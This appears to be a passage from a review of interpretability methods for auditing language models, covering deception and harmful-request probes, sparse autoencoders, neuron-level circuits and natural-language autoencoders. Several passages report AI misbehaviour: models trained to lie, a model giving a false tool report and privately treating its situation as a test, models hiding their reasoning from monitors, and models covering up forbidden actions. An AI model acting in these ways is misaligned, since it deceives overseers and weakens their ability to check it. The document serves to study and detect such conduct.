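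Finally, the labels may be wrong. Researchers often test lie detectors on models that they have trained to lie. Al Zami and colleagues cite work showing that many of these models do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. Such a model may only have learned to say something false, in which case a probe for lies should find nothing.

Auditors can narrow the possibilities by collecting a few reliable examples from the situation they care about and training a new probe on them. If the probe works, the information was present all along. If several kinds of probe fail at several layers, but succeed on other concepts that the model plainly has, the information is more likely to be absent, though this is still hard to prove.

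### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Recent deception probes have a consistent pattern: near-perfect scores on data like their training data and much lower ones elsewhere. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a 9-billion-parameter model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison on two unfamiliar sets. The AUCs were:

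| | Similar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets | 0.689 on average |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | up to 1.000 | 0.722 at best |
| Al Zami and colleagues, probes trained on one set | 0.983 on average | 0.732 on average |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.869 to 0.950 | 0.606 to 0.874 |

The methods differ, but the gap is too consistent for one bad dataset to explain. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what affected performance. Each probe learned from simple facts that the model stated under an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The wording of that instruction explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained less than 3%.

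They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Using the best instruction for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they could pick that instruction only after seeing the results. The best single probe for all ten datasets, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. An auditor who knows what kind of lie to expect can do better than one looking for deception in general.

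Good results on unfamiliar data can also mislead if those data share an incidental pattern with the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the best probe scored 0.992 on one unfamiliar set, but no probe scored above 0.706 on the other. In the first set, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the preceding instructions. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography that scored 1.000 on lies about science and history. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template.

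Training on a wider range of lies helps. Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.732 on unfamiliar sets when trained on one set, and 0.850 when trained on all the others together. Their best role-play direction did better on Llama, at 0.916, but worse than an ordinary probe on Qwen. Breadth may also help explain why Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 99.5% after training on their very large collection, although they tested only one kind of lie, about a hidden goal.

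Lie detectors still perform poorly at strict thresholds. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed only 1% of honest answers to be flagged, none of the six detectors they tested caught even half of the lies on any of four models.

### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse in probes for harmful requests, which should be easier to detect because the evidence is in the user's text and nobody has to establish what the model believes. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but recognised between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests in two new collections.

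A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, so the team suspected that the probes also relied on wording. The team had a language model replace the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these new requests as harmless. When the team rephrased the harmless requests so that they no longer resembled the originals, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how people in the training data phrased harmful requests.

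This is strong evidence against those probes, but each was trained on just one harmful and one harmless collection. The new collections also contained only harmful requests, so the low scores may partly reflect a badly placed threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained on many collections and tested on one they had left out. On HarmBench, one of the collections where Wang and colleagues' probes had scored poorly, the AUC for a Llama model was about 0.81.

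David and Fomin raised this to 0.91 by adding an instruction after the user's message to classify the message as malicious or benign. Across the collections, telling the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining either, improved the ranking about as much, so they do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. They trained the probes on invented conversations and tested them mostly on real ones. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the task, using roughly a millionth of the compute. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

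The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for detecting cyberattack requests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 9% of straightforward attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 21% of them. The team got the best results by combining the two, with the probe handling the clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to the language model. The combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used probes of this kind to protect Gemini.

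### Cheap tests of a stated norm

A probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens every exchange with a linear probe and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. An auditor can run hundreds of probes on every conversation, which is more checks than human reviewers could practically make.

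Other people can also check a probe's results by labelling new transcripts, measuring the errors and publishing counterexamples. Because the definition comes before the test, they can judge the results against a stated norm. For example, a lawyer who thinks a probe for missing security measures is wrong about a case can argue from the text of CATO's factor. This matters when an audit has to show that a model meets a legal or company standard, though people may still dispute the definition.

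But a probe can test only for concepts that someone has listed. Al Zami and colleagues started with role-play directions from an earlier team, whose deceptive characters all lied by controlling what they disclosed. None pretended not to know something. At layer 20 of Llama, the resulting direction usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than false denials of knowledge (AUC 0.148). Al Zami and colleagues noticed the gap because a benchmark happened to include such denials, and they added characters who deny what they know.

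An auditor without such a benchmark might still get a clue if two transcripts scored almost the same on every probe but the model misled the user in only one, as with the two identical soybean entries. But somebody would first have to notice that the user was misled, and auditors look inside a model partly to find cases that nobody has noticed.

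## Extracting the model's own features

A sparse autoencoder needs neither a definition of deception nor labelled transcripts, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to test for. But two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different features, so it isn't obvious to what extent the features are the model's own.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

Much of a language model's computation takes place in units called neurons. Each layer has thousands of them, and each neuron computes one number for every token. Early attempts to interpret neurons one by one, which would be the simplest way to find out what a model represents, had poor results. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf,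 2025) reports that only 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses a combination of neurons for each concept, and each neuron is part of many combinations. The combinations seldom interfere because any one text involves only a few of the concepts.

Nick Cammarata helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that neurons mix meanings mainly because they grow from one meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

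Cammarata trained an image-recognition network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. This seriously challenges superposition in that network, because if a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mixed them. The evidence for language models is thinner, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

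### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder converts an activation **x** into a long list of feature strengths **z**, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the common top-k version, which Peng and colleagues set out, the two steps are

**z** = ReLU(TopK(E · (**x** − **a**) + **b**))

**x̂** = D · **z** + **c**

E and D are tables of weights, and **a**, **b** and **c** are lists of constants. TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, which the decoder adds to the activation when that feature has a strength of 1.

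Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖**x̂** − **x**‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the rebuilt activation and the original. Another version has no fixed limit on the number of active features, but adds a penalty for their total strength:

‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three features with these directions: law, (1, 0); French, (0, 1); and French legal text, (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, all constants are zero, and *k* is 1. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder gives French legal text a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

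| Activation | Law | French | French legal text | Feature kept | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | French legal text | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | French | (0, 2) | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | Law | (4, 0) | 1 |

The law and French features could also rebuild (3, 4), as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the top-k rule allows only one feature here. The penalty would favour the single feature too, because λ would multiply a total strength of 5 instead of 7.

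In the last row, the autoencoder keeps only law, so an auditor who looked at the active features would not see that the activation also contained some French. Real autoencoders also leave out part of the activation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this remainder among the drawbacks of autoencoders, because it is part of the model's computation but has no interpretation.

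### From a feature to a label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, auditors run the model on many texts and collect some that activate the feature strongly and some that do not. A person or a language model compares the two groups and describes what the strongly activating texts share. Peng and colleagues reprint several labels from work on an Anthropic model, including "Meningitis symptoms", "Everything's bigger in Texas" and "Something that ends in 'it'".

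The next step is to test the label on new texts. In a simulation test, a second language model receives only the label and a text, and predicts how strong the feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Most neurons in GPT-2 XL failed this test. In a detection test, the second model predicts only whether the text activates the feature. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high simulation score may partly reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns.

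Both tests concern the texts that activate a feature, and a feature may have an effect that its label does not suggest. One that is active on French text might do no more than make accented letters likelier. To find out, auditors intervene, usually by adding a multiple of the feature's direction **d** to the activation:

**x**′ = **x** + α**d**

In the example, adding 3 times the French direction to (4, 1) gives (4, 4). If the model then starts writing in French, the label describes what the feature does as well as what activates it. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot brought the bridge into every answer. Auditors can also subtract a feature to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

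### How accurate the labels are

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had a language model label the features of autoencoders with about 32,000 features each. They then tested how well each label distinguished 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8, so many labels give only a rough idea of what activates a feature.

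A high score can also mislead, because it depends on the texts used for comparison. Suppose someone labels the feature for French legal text "French". The label will score perfectly if all the inactive passages are in English, but it will fail if they include French recipes. Peng and colleagues point out that a generic label can distinguish the texts that activate a feature most strongly from random ones, while a label that is too specific may miss texts that activate it moderately. An auditor testing the label "deception" should therefore include honest passages about secrets, crime and fiction.

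Most published tests compare a label with a feature's activity, so they do not show whether two labellers would describe the feature in the same way. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the model that writes them. However, Paulo and Belrose report a pair of nearly identical features from two autoencoders that were labelled "Adverbs that express frequency" and "Adverbs indicating frequency". They chose this pair for its high scores, so it is weak evidence about typical features.

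Whether two labels for a feature apply to the same texts matters more than how similar their wording is. Auditors could have two labellers work separately, use each label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and measure the agreement between the two sets of predictions with kappa. They could start with the few features on which an audit's conclusion depends.

### Do the features belong to the model?

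A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. If the model had one natural set of features, the seed should hardly affect which features the autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

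The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Judging by the trend, training a few more would not bring this figure close to zero.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. An auditor who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably have missed the legal feature and seen no sign that anything was missing.

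The proportion of features that recur across seeds depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% recurred, but their autoencoders were smaller and used the strength penalty instead of the top-k rule. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders with the penalty overlap more. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Even if a method produces the same features every time, they may still be an arbitrary division of the activations.

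The size of the dictionary, the full set of features, affects what each feature represents. A small autoencoder might have one feature for legal text, while a larger one has separate features for contracts and court rulings and none for legal text in general. Researchers call this feature splitting.

A related problem, absorption, occurs when a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Chanin and colleagues in which a feature for words starting with L could fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" had its own feature. In the earlier example, the French feature is at zero on the French legal text, whose activation is (3, 4), because the more specific feature already accounts for the whole activation. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent. In an audit, a general feature for deception might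 stay at zero while a model falsely denied insider trading, if the autoencoder had a separate feature for such denials.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) questioned whether autoencoders find basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions and found that it could break them down further. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, might combine scientists, Germany and fame. So the features in a larger dictionary may be narrower without being more basic.

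Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply that a model could have one underlying set of features even though different autoencoders find different features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that the combinations vary enough. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can describe all the activations exactly with fewer features per text. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many features for some texts.

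The example of French and law suggests why. Suppose a dictionary has features for law and French legal text but none for French. It can describe a French legal text with one feature, but it can't easily describe a French poem at (0, 1). Feature strengths can't be negative, so the dictionary can't subtract law from French legal text. It would need an extra feature for "not law", with direction (−1, 0), to rebuild the poem as 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.75 × (−1, 0). That takes two features where one feature for French would do. An autoencoder trained on enough poems, recipes and contracts would do better with separate features for French and law.

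According to the theory, autoencoders with a suitable limit on active features should find the most common features first, and larger autoencoders should add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector instead of writing a reply. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,000 features had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method for finding the main directions of variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The team also examined categories that contain narrower ones, such as those in geography and biology. Some general features disappeared as the autoencoders grew, as splitting would suggest, but came back in the largest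 ones alongside the specific features.

These results are good evidence that common features are more than accidents of training, but weaker evidence that rare ones are. Seventy percent of 4,000 features is about 2,800, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose had found that the features absent from every other autoencoder included the rarest, which fits the theory, but also some that activated often, which the theory explains less easily. Embedding models may also differ from models that write answers one token at a time.

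The rare features may be the ones that matter to auditors. If a model hides its reasons in one conversation out of 10,000, the theory predicts that a feature specific to this behavior will be among the last an autoencoder finds.

Other researchers have changed how they train autoencoders. In nested autoencoders, a small group of features has to rebuild the activations by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This discourages absorption because a general feature in the smallest group must still activate in cases that a specific feature outside the group also covers. Paulo and Belrose also describe work by Marks and colleagues, who improved top-k autoencoders by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. That makes the features more consistent, but because the training imposes this agreement, it isn't evidence that the features are the model's own.

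### Where human vocabulary returns

People still influence the result before, during and after the extraction.

Auditors begin by choosing the autoencoder's training text. An autoencoder trained on customer-service chats is unlikely to devote a feature to nerve agents, even if the model has learned a great deal about them. In tests by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared at most 59% of their features, so this choice can determine what an audit finds. Bloomfield made a similar objection to rule induction, that somebody still had to choose the examples. Auditors can include transcripts of the behaviour that worries them, but they need some idea of it beforehand.

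Researchers also have to decide which features to look at. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a June collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, write that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens. Anthropic's researchers usually look for important features in transcripts where a model did something concerning. For Claude Opus 4.6, they also compared prompts that differed in a chosen respect, to isolate the relevant features. In both cases, people decided what counted as concerning or relevant before they looked for features.

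Der and colleagues tried to reduce the number of feature activations an auditor has to examine by averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. If 50 features are active at each of 500 tokens, an ordinary autoencoder produces 25,000 feature activations, while one trained on averages produces 50.

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic. The averaged version's strongest features concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it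 succeeded only 74% of the time with averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones, which often identify specific words.

Leaving out the boring features can remove evidence an auditor needs. For example, a filter that removed features for digits could have hidden the two competing mechanisms behind Claude Opus 4.6's false report about the tool.

Finally, someone has to put the feature into words. Feldhus and Kopf note that a description can't go beyond the concepts in the texts used to produce it. If a feature responds to both legal threats and medical warnings, but the labeller sees only legal documents, "legal threats" will seem like a good label. Auditors could catch this mistake by collecting activating texts from several sources, but a labeller who has no word for what the texts share will probably still choose the closest familiar one.

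### Reading neurons directly

A neuron is part of the model, so it does not change with an autoencoder's seed. Arora and colleagues asked whether researchers had stopped using neurons too soon. They looked for circuits, small groups of units that account for a particular behaviour. They tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

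To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Suppose the preference for "does" is 4 points in the full model, 0 when every unit is averaged, and 3.6 when only the circuit is left intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.6 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.9. They also checked that replacing the circuit's units with their averages removed the preference.

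In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used a layer's output, after its neurons had been mixed together. Using the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. Another task required the model to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

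However, subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour with an obvious right answer. To trace a circuit for deception, an auditor would first need to specify an output to explain, and would again face the difficulty of defining deception.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Like Cammarata, they work at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

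AI agents then ran experiments to describe the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with the label "French", random text makes this an easy test. The label "western US states" might score nearly as well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Two other results are more impressive. Replacing a removed neuron's activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the activations were strong. The language model could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

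Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units, and estimates that about 90% of the units examined in another model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Around 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. If the estimate is right, auditors could avoid the problem of seeds, but they would still have to choose which neurons to examine and how to label them.

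### Shared dictionaries and descriptions in words

Some researchers train one sparse dictionary on two models at once, often to find out what further training has changed. Such a dictionary, called a crosscoder, uses one list of feature strengths for a text and a separate decoder for each model:

**x̂**₁ = D₁ · **z** + **c**₁ and **x̂**₂ = D₂ · **z** + **c**₂

A feature whose direction is long in D₂ but close to zero in D₁ helps reconstruct only the second model's activations. An auditor comparing a model before and after safety training could start with such features. This narrows the search without requiring a list of concepts, although the features still need labels and may depend on the random seed.

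A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when

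‖reconstructor(verbalizer(**x**)) − **x**‖²

is small. This is the method that described Claude Opus 4.6 as about to complete a deceptive response.

This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being accurate or easy to understand, so the two networks could in principle develop a code in which a phrase about the weather stands for something unrelated. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they mentioned a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and the team checked its findings with other methods. AI agents that used the descriptions also did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned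 model.

The descriptions spare auditors from labelling thousands of features, but they depend more on human vocabulary than a sparse autoencoder does. An autoencoder can at least assign an unfamiliar pattern its own number, and an auditor can then study the texts that activate it. A description has to use existing words, and the auditor may not notice that they fit the pattern badly.

Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, a method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large body of text, but some positions are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and largely discards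 the groups that give poor results. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens produces tokens instead of numbered features, so its output is quick to read but limited to concepts that tokens can express.

### What laboratories now want from these methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in 2025 that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, after these had failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as detecting a known concept. In December of that year, the team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and seven colleagues. The team was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now prefers problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

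Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at other levels of detail. Anthropic has not necessarily given up on autoencoders, since in June Der and colleagues still called them a valuable tool for studying behaviours that matter for safety.

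One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that call for an explanation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They have the transcript, so they can start with the features active in it and test those by intervention, even if their dictionary is far from complete.

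## What each approach finds when both are tried

When researchers know which concept they want to find, a probe trained on labelled examples usually does better than the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the main audits where researchers planted a flaw for others to find, these features have also added little to what auditors could learn by searching the training data or questioning the model well. The features ought to have had the advantage there, because nobody had told the auditors what the flaw was.

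### Detecting known concepts

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained ordinary probes on the full activation and autoencoder probes on up to 128 features, those whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples.

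The team tested whether features would help someone who already had other tools. For each task, they ran five standard methods, chose the one that did best on a set of validation examples, and scored it on fresh test examples. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes included. An autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but test performance fell slightly overall, because a method that does best on validation examples can still do worse on test examples.

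Features did no better on average when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made positive examples rare, or gave some examples the wrong label. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature almost perfectly identified English sentences containing "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

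Using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for features over ordinary probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which features did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from many tokens.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts, which they took from the published labels of autoencoder features. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, along with some difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave every answer a score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (*a*),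 following the instruction (*b*) and reading fluently (*c*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a method gains nothing by making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge when the user wanted a recipe. The averages across two sizes of Gemma 2 were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
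|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

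The two autoencoder rows suggest that the labels caused much of the trouble with detection. A feature whose published label matched the concept did poorly, but the same autoencoder usually contained another feature that did well, and labelled examples were enough to find it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection scores also need some caution because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. As with the passages about trade secrets, the wording was enough to identify most of the concepts.

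Prompting was by far the best way to steer the models, which is unsurprising because developers train them to follow instructions. This matters less for an audit, because a prompt can't show whether a particular direction affects the model's behaviour.

### What changed in the 2026 steering result

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders. The full title says that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting still did better.

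They replaced the published labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including those on cooking, law and sports. A feature was labeled "baseball" if most of the posts it was active on had that tag and it was active on most of the posts with that tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.59. Features with the published labels had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on that model.

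The improvement is large, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the forum tags than with the old labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than many feature descriptions, so LoRA might have scored higher with the tags too.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the autoencoder had a good matching feature. AxBench sampled its concepts at random, and there, using labelled examples to pick a better feature for a given concept did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some features control what their labels describe, but an auditor with a particular concept in mind can't assume that the autoencoder has such a feature for it. The labels came from people's tags, so this success for extracted features depended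 on a human-supplied concept vocabulary.

### DeepMind's test, and what it measured

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried autoencoders on harmful requests. They expected a probe that used only a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, because it would have less scope to learn quirks of the training set. They trained on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safeguards), and tested on other collections with new jailbreaks.

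Contrary to the researchers' prediction, probes that used five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new datasets, while ordinary probes did very well on both. Further training the autoencoder on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Features did help the team clean its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the comparison, so the ordinary probes benefited too. This may partly explain why these probes worked on new data when those of Wang and colleagues had failed.

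The team decided to put less effort into autoencoders partly because of the experiment. Its other reasons included negative results from other groups, defects such as absorption, and a shortage of convincing successes. The team still expected autoencoders to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion of the post that the probing test could not show whether an autoencoder had divided up the activations well. Marks thought that probes built on even a perfect set of features might not perform better on new data. In this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Marks also did not count a probe as interpretability if nobody examines its direction. When such a probe performs best, the result suggests that the task did not require understanding the model, which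 counts against interpretability in general as much as against autoencoders.

A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that it would have been acceptable for the autoencoder to do slightly worse. The wide gap suggested that either the autoencoder had missed the concept or the model didn't have it.

Another commenter described how an autoencoder could lose to a probe because it captured the model's own concept accurately. Suppose the model uses a concept that agrees with people's idea of harmful intent in 98% of cases. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would be marked wrong on the other 2%, while a probe trained on people's labels could learn to get them right. The test measures agreement with the human definition, but an auditor who wants to predict the model needs the model's version. The commenter suggested using features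 to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. I find no flaw in this argument, but it does not account for the features that failed on French.

Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in a different kind of problem, where people can name the concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might tell users either what it believes or what it expects them to believe. Both policies produce the same answer whenever the user is right, and in the other cases researchers may not know which answer is right. Marks and others had tried a simple version of this with a classifier that had come to rely on gender. They read the feature labels and removed the gender-related features, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks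 accepted that the task had been easier than it looked. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these failures with autoencoders' successes elsewhere. They argue that autoencoders do well when researchers are trying to discover concepts. Detection and steering, where autoencoders do worse than other methods, start from a concept that somebody has already named.

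The main example is a study of news headlines and the engagement each one received. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the headlines, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more engagement". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, counts of short phrases or a language model asked directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

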